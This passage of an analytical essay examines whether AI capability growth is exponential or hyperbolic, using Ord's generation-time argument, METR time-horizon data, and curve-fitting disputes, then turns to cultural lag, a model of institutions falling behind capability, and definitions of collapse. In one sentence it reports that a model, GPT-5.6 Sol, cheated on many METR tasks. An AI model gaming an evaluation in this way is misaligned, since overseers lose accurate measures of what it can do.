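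Most recent models of AI capability growth use the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability and any r above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord argues that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in steps, because someone or something has to design, build and test each new system. He calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

When capability grows in steps, it stays finite after any finite number of them, so the loop must repeat infinitely many times before the singular date. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Capability must also grow without limit as the steps accumulate, but this condition is easy to meet. Ord proved that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a singularity.

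| Generation time | What each turn of the loop does to capability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always one year | Doubles it | Exponential growth |
| Always one year | Squares it | Faster than exponential, no singularity |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years | Multiplies it by 2ᴬ | Far faster than exponential, no singularity |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years | Adds one unit | Singularity after two years |
| Shrinks to one week and stays there | Doubles it | Exponential growth, doubling every week |

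The size of the steps has little effect on whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time. In the third row, capability grows extremely fast but is finite on every date. In the fourth row, each machine is only slightly better than the last, but capability still becomes infinite after two years because the machines arrive faster and faster.

A falling doubling time can wrongly suggest that a singularity is approaching. If capability starts at 2 and each yearly generation squares it, it rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The average doubling time halves each year, but no singularity follows because each generation still takes a year. Ord would like AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

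He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A new technology for making chips can take decades to develop, and a better way of training a model can take months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, those rewrites will soon stop producing much improvement. A laboratory runs many of these improvement loops at once, and their overlap may make progress look continuous. The overlap doesn't produce a singularity as long as every loop that matters has some minimum length.

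Ord expects a series of phases instead of a singularity. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As machines take over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential, and later it levels off as improvements run out. Growth during an intelligence explosion would then normally be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite on every date.

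An explosion would therefore be hard to detect early, because whether the generation times add up to a finite total depends on all future generation times. A few years of measurements can make one answer more likely but cannot settle it. Ord also warns that the process could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI merely sped up research tenfold, the shape of the curve would be unchanged, but society would get a decade of progress every year.

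### What is speeding up AI research

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the note *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

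If he is right, the most important improvements come from the software loop, which has the shortest generation times. That makes rapid feedback more plausible than if progress depended mainly on larger computers. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. And algorithmic progress can be fast without its growth rate rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If that rate stays constant, efficiency grows exponentially, with a doubling time of under five months.

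There is some evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

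Even if the factor of two is exactly right, it does not establish a runaway loop. Doubling the speed of research cuts a doubling time of eight months to four, but growth remains exponential. A runaway loop would require the factor itself to keep rising, to four and then eight, and outsiders have only one figure for it.

### The dispute over METR's task lengths

METR also produces the series that people most often extrapolate. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, record how long the tasks take, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. So a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run unattended.

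When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the task-completion time horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to that month much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

After METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a frequent subject, announced the opposite result. He fitted the formula

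H = C/(T − t)^q

where H is the horizon, T is the singular date and C is a constant. A larger q makes the curve bend differently and moves the date. In his fits, the horizon became infinite on 6 November 2025 with q at 1, on 6 May 2026 with q at 2 and on 15 November 2026 with q at 3. Even with q at 1, the squared error was only a third of the exponential's. He added that an infinite horizon would not necessarily mean superintelligence, since METR's tasks do not test for research breakthroughs.

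Another contributor, gjm, found from the code that the comparison was unfair. The program fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so the curve can miss the largest values by a wide margin. The program then compared the errors in hours, where those misses count most. When gjm fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential's error was about half that of the hyperbola with q at 2. When gjm fitted both to the logarithms, the exponential again fitted better. The first contributor agreed and corrected his post.

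The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola without proving that growth was exponential. As gjm pointed out, an exponential of an exponential fitted the same data almost equally well and implied much faster growth. An S-shaped curve also fitted almost equally well but implied much slower growth. All three of the singular dates above have since passed. Between the first two dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours.

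However, the trend did get steeper. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for models released since 2023, compared with METR's original seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again once companies devote a large part of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains. A single change of pace could be the start of a hyperbola or a move from one exponential to another. Hanson and Roodman disagree about ten thousand years of economic history because of a similar ambiguity.

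METR's latest measurements do not settle whether AI capability follows a runaway curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents new measurements that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on work requiring judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

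### How far the task lengths can be trusted

The longest time horizons are the least certain, and they are the ones needed to distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite it was using at the time took people that long, according to Metavert. Many of the human completion times are also estimates. When METR introduced the suite in January, it had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks (METR, 2026).

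Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain because the model cheated on so many tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

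The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in those human times, as large as the typical difference between two people's times, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the recent pace, that is equivalent to about five months of progress.

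Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them half an hour are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early exponential growth could result from using human time as the scale.

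The trend also depends on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is more reliable than people are. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units known to be equal, as degrees of temperature are. If he is right, a chart can show that one model is better than another but not that progress as a whole is exponential.

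Ord points out that taking the logarithm of a measure can turn an exponential into a straight line but cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Whether there is a singularity is therefore less sensitive to the choice of scale than whether growth is exponential. Time horizons are an exception. A model that fails once in every hundred steps can work for a hundred steps on average, but its average run becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, even if nothing else changes. Ord thinks METR's horizon behaves somewhat like this, so it could become infinite while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

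Success on tidy tasks may also carry over poorly to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. The ratios are rough because the internal tasks are messier and the companies define success differently. Still, a rapid trend on METR's tasks is much stronger evidence of progress on work that a computer can check than of progress on other work.

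### Five series and one hyperbola

The blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) shows how easily a hyperbolic fit can produce a date. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five series: scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge; the number of tokens a dollar buys; the gaps between major model releases; the share of code written by AI; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. He was careful about the method, and announced a singularity on a Tuesday in 2034, giving the time to the millisecond as a joke.

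When Pedersen searched for the singularity date that best fitted all five series together, he always got the latest date he allowed the computer to consider. A hyperbola whose singularity is very far away is almost a straight line, and a straight line fits most noisy data well enough. So he looked for series that fitted one particular date better than earlier or later ones, and found that only the count of papers did. Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores after a reader pointed out that they were wrong, and the date did not change.

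Pedersen concluded that human excitement about machines was accelerating while the machines improved at a constant rate, but the constant rate does not follow from his data. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and the series on AI-written code had only two points, which a hyperbola of this kind can always fit perfectly. The number of papers that mention emergence depends on fashion and on how many people work in the field. Pedersen's date is when a formula for the number of such papers breaks down, and nothing in his data connects that date to what AI can do.

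### Ceilings

A score with a maximum can't follow a runaway curve for long, even if the underlying ability keeps growing quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The score had risen nearly twentyfold in 14 months, but it could rise by only another 2.4 percentage points.

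The odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no such limit. They rose from about 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1, an increase of more than 700 times. If the odds rose by the same factor over the next 14 months, the score would go from 97.6% to about 99.997%, a gain of fewer than three points, compared with more than 90 in the first period. A flat line at the top of a benchmark shows that the test has run out of problems the model cannot solve, so harder problems are needed to find out whether the model is still improving.

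Some ceilings are limits on growth in the world rather than limits of a test. The physicist Theodore Modis has argued that apparently exponential progress is the early part of an S-shaped curve. He compiled one of the lists of historical milestones that Kurzweil drew on, running from the origin of the Milky Way to modern inventions. Lists of this kind can support either a peak or an explosion. Modis fitted an S-curve to his milestones and concluded that the pace of change was close to its peak and would soon decline. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to similar milestones and found a singularity date of 2029, though they warned against using it for prediction.

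Modis is surely right that growth must slow eventually, and nobody in the debate seriously disputes it. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. If capability levels off only after rising many thousandfold, a hyperbola or an exponential can still describe nearly all of the rise correctly. The objection therefore matters for a forecast only if the ceiling would slow growth during the period it covers, and so far nobody has shown where the ceiling is.

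The data are unlikely to reveal a ceiling much in advance. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only 10% when the quantity reaches a tenth of its maximum. Doubling times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis varied by nearly 10% between methods. METR sees no sign of slowing in its series and declines to fit an S-curve, because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

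Whether a ceiling is near also depends on how soon growth would reach it. With a doubling time of four months, a ceiling a thousand times today's level is ten doublings, or 40 months, away, and a ceiling a million times today's level is 80 months away. Someone can therefore believe that AI has enormous room to improve and still expect its exponential growth to end within a decade.

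## The argument that institutions cannot keep up

A growth curve contains nothing about courts or parliaments, so anyone who expects fast growth to bring them down needs an argument that connects the two. Most versions have four steps:

1. Capability grows faster and faster.
2. Institutions adapt at a limited speed.
3. The gap between capability and institutions therefore widens.
4. A wide enough gap stops institutions from doing their work.

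The evidence for the first step is mixed, but the other three steps are about institutions and might hold even if capability grew only exponentially. Sociologists and economists debated them long before anyone spoke of a technological singularity.

### How slowly institutions adapt

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay "cultural lag". He used "material culture" for things such as factories, machines and houses, and "adaptive culture" for the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to them. A new machine often creates a need for a new law, but the law usually comes later, and until then the existing laws fit the machine badly. In *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), the historian Benoît Godin credits Ogburn with the first conceptual framework for studying innovation.

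Ogburn examined one case in detail, workplace accidents. By one estimate, industrial accidents in the United States killed about 25,000 people in 1913 and disabled another 700,000 for at least four weeks. Injured workers could sue their employers for negligence, but the courts accepted three defences that made these cases very hard to win: the worker had knowingly taken the risk, the worker had also been careless, or a fellow worker had made the mistake. State legislatures began to weaken these defences in 1885, but most did so slowly. New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents and found that 44% of the injured had received nothing, not even their medical expenses.

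Ogburn saw a fair solution in workmen's compensation laws, which pay injured workers according to the injury, without a lawsuit over negligence. He judged that the country had needed these laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, but it did not have them on a large scale until about 1915, a lag of about half a century.

The later date is fairly firm, but the earlier one depends on when the law ought to have changed. Ogburn's comparable census figures on occupations went back only to 1870, so he could not use them to tell when accidents had first become a serious problem. Measured from 1884, when Germany had a compensation scheme, the American lag is 31 years.

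Later critics have made more general objections. Osborne argues in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* that Ogburn's hypothesis has serious problems of measurement and causal explanation, and that Ogburn assumed both that the parts of a culture normally fit together and that change is progress. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the idea stayed popular despite such criticism because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something impartially. These criticisms are good reasons to distrust any exact figure for a lag, but weaker reasons to doubt that institutions are often late, since many injured Americans went uncompensated for three decades after Germany had found a remedy.

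Ogburn's explanation of the delay is more useful than his measurement of it. Sometimes nobody has invented the law or organisation that a new situation needs, though this can't explain the delay in compensation, because the German scheme already existed. Most American state legislatures met only every two years, often for short sessions. Workers suffered the accidents, but society had to approve the remedy, and many of the people who would have to pay for it had no reason to hurry. An institution may also serve several purposes, so a change that helps one can harm another. People also become attached to a constitution or a form of marriage for its own sake.

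Only some of these causes limit speed. A legislature that sits every second year will be slow however urgent the problem is. Resistance from employers, however, is a conflict of interest, which can end suddenly when the balance of power shifts. American states held out against compensation for decades and then adopted it rapidly. An institution that has not changed for forty years may therefore be able to change quickly if the people who run it want it to.

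The American writer Alvin Toffler was more concerned with how much change an individual can take. His 1970 book *Future Shock* is named after the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He drew on research which found that US Navy sailors fell ill more often at sea if they had recently been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, a marriage or a move. This supports the idea of a limit on personal upheaval, but it doesn't show that faster technology pushes people past that limit, since people marry and lose relatives in slow-changing societies too. Toffler also did not think the speed of organisations was fixed. He expected them to cope by replacing permanent departments with temporary teams, which he called "ad-hocracy".

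### A century of events in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate what it would be like if events moved faster than people could deliberate. They imagine that everything people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which took 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

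The danger comes from uneven acceleration. If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and speech, the same history would take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances exactly as it did from 1925 to 2025, over the full hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it.

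The missile crisis fits the first version but only partly fits the second. Leaders who think at the old speed also draft ultimatums at that speed, so a crisis between them would not necessarily shrink to 31 hours. New weapons could still shorten the time available, as missiles did when they replaced bombers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the first US approval of a Covid vaccine as a real example of a fixed schedule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse cautiously suggest that the notice rule was one reason for the delay, though it can account for only about half of that time. New vaccines ordinarily wait much longer for approval, so the episode is at least as good an example of an agency speeding up in an emergency.

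### Whether the gap has to widen

Ogburn feared that lags would pile up if material culture kept changing faster. The encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag* describes a later essay in which he gave several examples. But according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he also thought that a bad fit sets off forces that push society towards a new equilibrium, and that new lags appear as people eliminate old ones. If so, whether lags accumulate depends on how strongly institutions respond.

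A small model makes the dependence clear. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements of real institutions. Let C be capability, and let I be the level of capability that institutions are suited to. Capability grows exponentially at rate g, and institutions respond to the gap at rate r:

C = eᵍᵗ

dI/dt = r(C − I)

If r is 5% a year, institutions close the gap at a yearly rate of 5% of its current size. The bigger the gap, the faster they change. Now write x for I/C, the share of present capability that institutions can handle. Since C grows at rate g, the equation becomes

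dx/dt = r − (r + g)x

When x is above r/(r + g), it falls, and when x is below that value, it rises. So x settles at r/(r + g), and turning the fraction upside down gives the ratio of capability to institutions:

C/I = 1 + g/r

The lag in years is the time since capability stood at the level that institutions now suit. Capability grows by a factor of eᵍᴸ in L years, so L = ln(1 + g/r)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm. With r at 5% a year, the results are:

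| Growth of capability per year | Ratio of capability to institutions | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 16.8 |
| 7% | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 15 | 3.9 |

In each row, capability keeps growing and institutions never catch up, but the ratio between them stays the same. The relative gap therefore need not widen under steady exponential growth, but it does widen if the growth rate rises. If growth goes from 7% to 70% a year, the ratio rises from 2.4 to 15.

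As growth gets faster, institutions fall fewer years behind but become a worse match for what people can do. Ogburn measured lags in years, and by that measure a country that took fifty years to respond to factory accidents and four years to respond to a later technology would have improved. It could still be much less well adapted than before, because so much more changes in each of those four years.

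Even a gap that eventually settles widens at first. If institutions start out matched to capability that grows at 7% a year, the ratio reaches 1.7 after ten years and 2.1 after twenty, then slowly approaches 2.4. Someone who measured only the first decade might reasonably, but wrongly, expect the mismatch to grow indefinitely.

Whether a constant ratio is reassuring depends on the harm. Suppose the ratio is 2.4, so courts can hear 42% of the cases people bring. That share stays the same, but at 7% growth the number of people without a hearing doubles about every ten years. With weapons, too, the absolute gap may matter more than the ratio, and in this model that gap always grows.

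The ratio stays constant only if institutions change by a larger amount every year. That may be possible for a tax authority, because a richer country can pay for more inspectors and better computers. It is harder for a legislature with a fixed number of members and sitting days. If institutions instead start level with capability and improve each year by 7% of their starting level, while capability grows at 7% a year, the ratio is 2.1 after 25 years, 7.4 after 50 and 137 after 100. Ordinary exponential growth in capability is therefore enough to make the ratio rise without limit when institutions improve by a fixed amount each year.

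Hyperbolic growth produces the same result even if institutions respond to the gap. The ratio always moves towards 1 + g/r, and on a hyperbola g rises without limit. In one example, capability starts growing at 7% a year and becomes infinite after 14.3 years, while institutions begin at the settled ratio of 2.4 and respond at 5% as before. The ratio is 3.5 after ten years, 19 after fourteen years and nearly 900 one day before capability becomes infinite. Institutions improve about fourteenfold over the period, far more than they would have under steady growth, but still fall further behind.

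An institution could fail long before any such date. Suppose a regulator can no longer do its work once the ratio passes 10. With steady 7% growth, the ratio never gets that high. If growth jumps to 70% a year and stays there, the ratio passes 10 after about three years, when capability has grown ninefold. The regulator fails without a singularity, or even any acceleration in growth after the initial jump. If the regulator could tolerate a ratio of only 2, it would fail after about 16 years of steady 7% growth, starting from a perfect match.

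Under this model, the argument depends on how quickly an institution responds and how large a mismatch it can tolerate. Both surely differ between institutions, and nobody has measured either well enough to predict when an institution will fail.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment fits the same formula. If everything speeds up tenfold, g and r both increase tenfold and the ratio stays at 2.4. If only technology speeds up, g rises from 7% to 70% and the ratio rises to 15.

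### What a wide gap does to an institution

Ogburn did not think that a bad fit between technology and custom normally destroys a society. He wrote that people can live under very different combinations of the two, even through periods of considerable maladjustment, though they might live better under others. American courts treated injured workers badly for decades, which was a serious failure in one branch of the law, but they went on hearing other cases. Ogburn suggested that lags might accumulate until people removed many of them at once in a revolution, but he added that his analysis was too rough to support a definite prediction. A revolution can also replace the institutions it removes with ones that work.

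In *What is Social Acceleration?*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa gives a more exact account of how institutions might fail to keep up. He separates three kinds of acceleration that people often confuse. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication, production and administration. The acceleration of social change means that jobs, family arrangements and political loyalties last less and less time. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more activities into a day.

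Rosa defines the present as the period over which past experience remains a reliable guide to what comes next. When social change speeds up, this period gets shorter, which he calls a contraction of the present. When it contracts faster in some parts of society than in others, those parts become desynchronised. Zantvoort, writing on the blog of the Journal of the History of Ideas, reports Rosa's view that change has become too fast for the slow deliberation that democracy requires. A parliament might debate a law on some technology for three years and pass it when hardly anyone uses that technology any more, so its decisions would matter less even though it still met and voted.

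Evidence that society as a whole is changing faster is thinner than one might expect. Rosa cites a comparison in which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took barely four to reach its 50-millionth connection. He warns that such figures don't settle the matter, because sociologists have no agreed definition of social change and so no agreed way to measure its speed. The historian Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen kinds of social change and put political change among the fastest, ahead of technical change. His ranking need not contradict the argument that politics lags behind technology, because that argument is mainly about the rules under which governments operate, which may stay almost the same while governments come and go quickly.

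Rosa has also argued that people are reaching a psychological limit. In Ouishare's interview *We have become too fast for nature*, he mentions heavy use of mental health services and says that almost everyone in his audiences raises a hand when he asks who has recently thought they should slow down to avoid burnout. But people who attend a lecture on acceleration are hardly typical, and feeling rushed does not mean being unable to run a court.

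The opposite danger is that institutions fail when growth slows. Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017), in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, define a modern society as one that needs growth, technical improvement and innovation to keep its institutions as they are. They compare capitalist economies to a bicycle, which is steadier when it moves faster and tips over when it stops. Without growth, companies close, people lose their jobs, tax revenue falls and governments lose legitimacy. They thought this was happening in Greece at the time.

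Rosa and his co-authors believe that the need for ever more growth must eventually undermine the stability that growth provides. But they accept that capitalist societies have so far recovered from many kinds of crises and often gained from them. That record counts against treating breakdown as inevitable, though it does not prove that the next crisis will end the same way. If they are right that these societies need growth to stay stable, a government that stopped growth to let its institutions catch up could cause the breakdown it was trying to prevent.

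### Governments that change the pace

Lag theories often treat technology as the only thing that changes on its own, with institutions following. LibreTexts' *Ogburns Theory* notes that people associate Ogburn with technological determinism, the view that technology determines a society's structure and values, but that the two do not match perfectly. He allowed that customs can change first. One of his examples of lag involves slow adaptation to peace rather than to an invention. Hopi villagers in Arizona had probably settled on high, flat-topped hills for protection against raids, and half a century after the raids stopped, most of them still lived there and carried up their water every day.

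The gap model has the same weakness as the simplest lag theories, because capability in it grows at rate g whatever institutions do. But governments fund research, grant patents, license power stations and go to war, all of which affect how fast capability grows.

The economic historian Karl Polanyi built an argument on this point in *The Great Transformation* (1944). His first example was enclosure in England, where landowners fenced off open fields and common land, often to replace crops with sheep. Enclosure raised the value of the land, and the wool trade it fed eventually helped make England rich, but it also emptied villages and left many people without homes or work. English governments passed laws against enclosure and prosecuted landowners from the 1490s to the 1640s, but it continued.

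Nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws against enclosure had been useless. Polanyi replied that a policy can fail to stop a change but still slow it, and that the speed of a change often matters as much as its direction. Whether evicted villagers could find work in weaving or elsewhere before they were ruined depended on how fast enclosure went compared with how fast they could adjust. He thought England avoided grave damage only because the Crown had slowed enclosure to a bearable pace.

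In the gap model, such a policy reduces g. If institutions respond at 5% a year and can tolerate a ratio of up to 3, a government has to keep growth at or below 10% a year. It does not need to prevent the change or know where it will end.

Polanyi's evidence that the Crown slowed enclosure is weaker than his reasoning. He acknowledged that the laws never seemed to have seriously obstructed it. Landowners packed juries with their servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a sheep pasture so that it would count as cropland. He had no estimate of how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws, so his claim that they saved the country is a plausible guess. If a government holds back a profitable technology, other countries may also go ahead with it, as Vinge pointed out about bans on automation.

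Polanyi thought the Industrial Revolution did much more damage because educated people had by then stopped believing that governments should slow economic change. He also denied that machines alone had caused the damage. Expensive machines were profitable only if their owners could always buy enough labour and raw materials to keep them running, so a commercial society that adopted them came to treat work and land as goods for sale. On this account, the market was what overwhelmed villages and older forms of poor relief. Since a market is an institution, some of the disruption attributed to technology may have come from one institution changing faster than the others could adapt.

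Institutions can also fail because people dismantle them too fast. In a foreword to a later edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that rapid transformation destroys old safety nets before new ones are ready. His starkest example was Russia in the 1990s, where reformers introduced a market economy before the government had built the legal system a market needs. Output fell by almost half, and the share of people in poverty rose from 2% to nearly 50%. The damage came from the speed and order of the reforms, not from capability outgrowing institutions, since the economy was shrinking.

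### Speeding institutions up

People can use new technology to adapt as well as to disrupt. Telegraphs, typewriters and computers made governments faster, and Rosa counts faster decisions and administration in ministries as a form of technical acceleration. In the gap model, if growth rises from 7% to 70% a year and the rate at which institutions respond rises from 5% to 50% a year, the ratio returns to 2.4. The argument that institutions cannot keep up therefore needs a reason why institutions would speed up less than everything else.

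MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the objection but give such a reason. They expect AI advisers to help considerably with difficult decisions. They want governments to start testing AI tools for decision-making and negotiation now, and to remove rules that make these tools needlessly hard to use. But they think that human brains and institutional schedules will still slow decisions, and that learning by trial and error over a human lifetime will be too slow. They also argue that some reforms of slow institutions are feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins. The bottleneck is less serious if people are willing to delegate more, since a government could let machines decide more and more questions without waiting for a person to review them.

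Faster tools also save less time than expected if they create more work. Rosa discusses a 1975 American survey of 2,406 people, in which owners of washing machines spent four more minutes a day at home than people without one, and owners of dishwashers one more minute. The figures are a rough guide, because families with a lot of laundry may be more likely to buy a machine. But time-use researchers concluded that households mostly used the time saved to do more work or do it better. Rosa argues that people run short of time whenever the number of things to do grows faster than the speed at which they can do them.

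The same could happen to a court. If software let judges decide cases twice as fast but made suing so easy that people brought three times as many, the judges would need 50% more time to deal with them all. Their backlog could grow even if they worked faster than any judges in history. In the model, both r and g would be higher, and only comparing them would show whether the court was better or worse off.

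Some delays also serve a purpose. Fifteen days' notice of an FDA meeting gives doctors and patients time to prepare, and a court hearing lets both sides answer each other. A court could clear its backlog and keep up with new cases by dropping hearings and letting a program decide cases from the written filings, but the people affected would have less influence over the result.

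## What counts as collapse: nuclear weapons and the territorial state

Writers on the singularity rarely define what it means for an institution to break down. A court that lets a program decide its cases has broken down under some definitions but not others. An institution under pressure can end up in at least five conditions, and collapse is only one of them.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Test | Example |
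|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The same institution does the same work by new means | The Bank of England stopped exchanging pounds for gold in 1931 and went on issuing pounds |
| Orderly replacement | A successor takes over the work as the old institution closes | Euro notes and coins replaced the German mark in 2002 |
| Capture | The institution keeps its power, but a faction uses it for its own ends | Tobacco companies swayed public policy for decades |
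| Hollowing out | The institution keeps its form, but its decisions no longer matter much | Romans went on becoming consuls for over 500 years after Augustus took power |
| Collapse | The work stops quickly and nobody else takes it up | Somalia's central government fell in 1991 and had no effective successor for years |

The tobacco example comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the industry used its money to influence both governments and popular attitudes. Capture is easy to confuse with hollowing out, because in both cases the offices remain while the public loses influence. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether honest officials could change much. An honest minister could change the policy of a captured health ministry because the ministry still has its power, whereas an honest Roman consul in the year 100 could have changed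 very little because the emperor commanded the army.

The tests work only if one specifies in advance which function an institution is supposed to perform. After Somalia's central bank closed, traders went on using its old banknotes, and in many places clan elders and religious courts settled disputes. The government had collapsed, but its currency had survived, and various substitutes had replaced the state's courts.

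### Falling returns on complexity

The best-known definition of collapse concerns whole societies. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter defined it as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means roughly how many specialised parts a society has, such as ranks, occupations and layers of government, and how closely a centre coordinates them. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a survey of explanations for collapse, still uses this definition.

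Tainter counted a society's loss of complexity as collapse only if the society had been at that level of complexity, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. The loss also had to take no more than a few decades, and he called anything slower weakness or decline. He considered Charlemagne's empire a failed attempt to build an empire, not a case of collapse, because it never became established.

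His definition is based on the number of parts, while the test in the table is whether work gets done, so the two can give different results. A government that doubled its number of departments while its courts stopped hearing cases would be gaining complexity by his definition but failing the test. Another passage from the book, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, is closer to the test because it describes a structure that serves the population and then "loses capability or disappears entirely".

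Tainter's explanation of collapse starts with how societies solve problems. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and canals, and they try the cheapest and most general solutions first, so later solutions cost more and achieve less. In one of his modern examples, removing all the organic waste from a sugar-processing plant costs 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. In another, world food production rose by 34% between 1951 and 1966, while spending rose by 63% on tractors, 146% on nitrate fertilisers and 300% on pesticides.

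As returns fall, a society uses up the reserves it once used to get through bad harvests and invasions, so a shock it would have survived earlier can now bring it down. Its members also get less for their taxes, and some would do better by leaving. Overtaxed peasants in the later Roman Empire put up little resistance to invaders. Eventually a society may pay for a large apparatus that delivers no more than a much smaller one used to. Breaking up then saves money, so Tainter described collapse as an economic adjustment, though a devastating one where most people cannot produce their own food.

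No ancient society left records good enough for us to measure these returns. Tainter relied instead on detailed histories of three collapses: the western Roman Empire, the lowland Maya and the Chaco society of the American Southwest. These histories make his mechanism plausible but don't show how far returns have to fall before a society is in danger.

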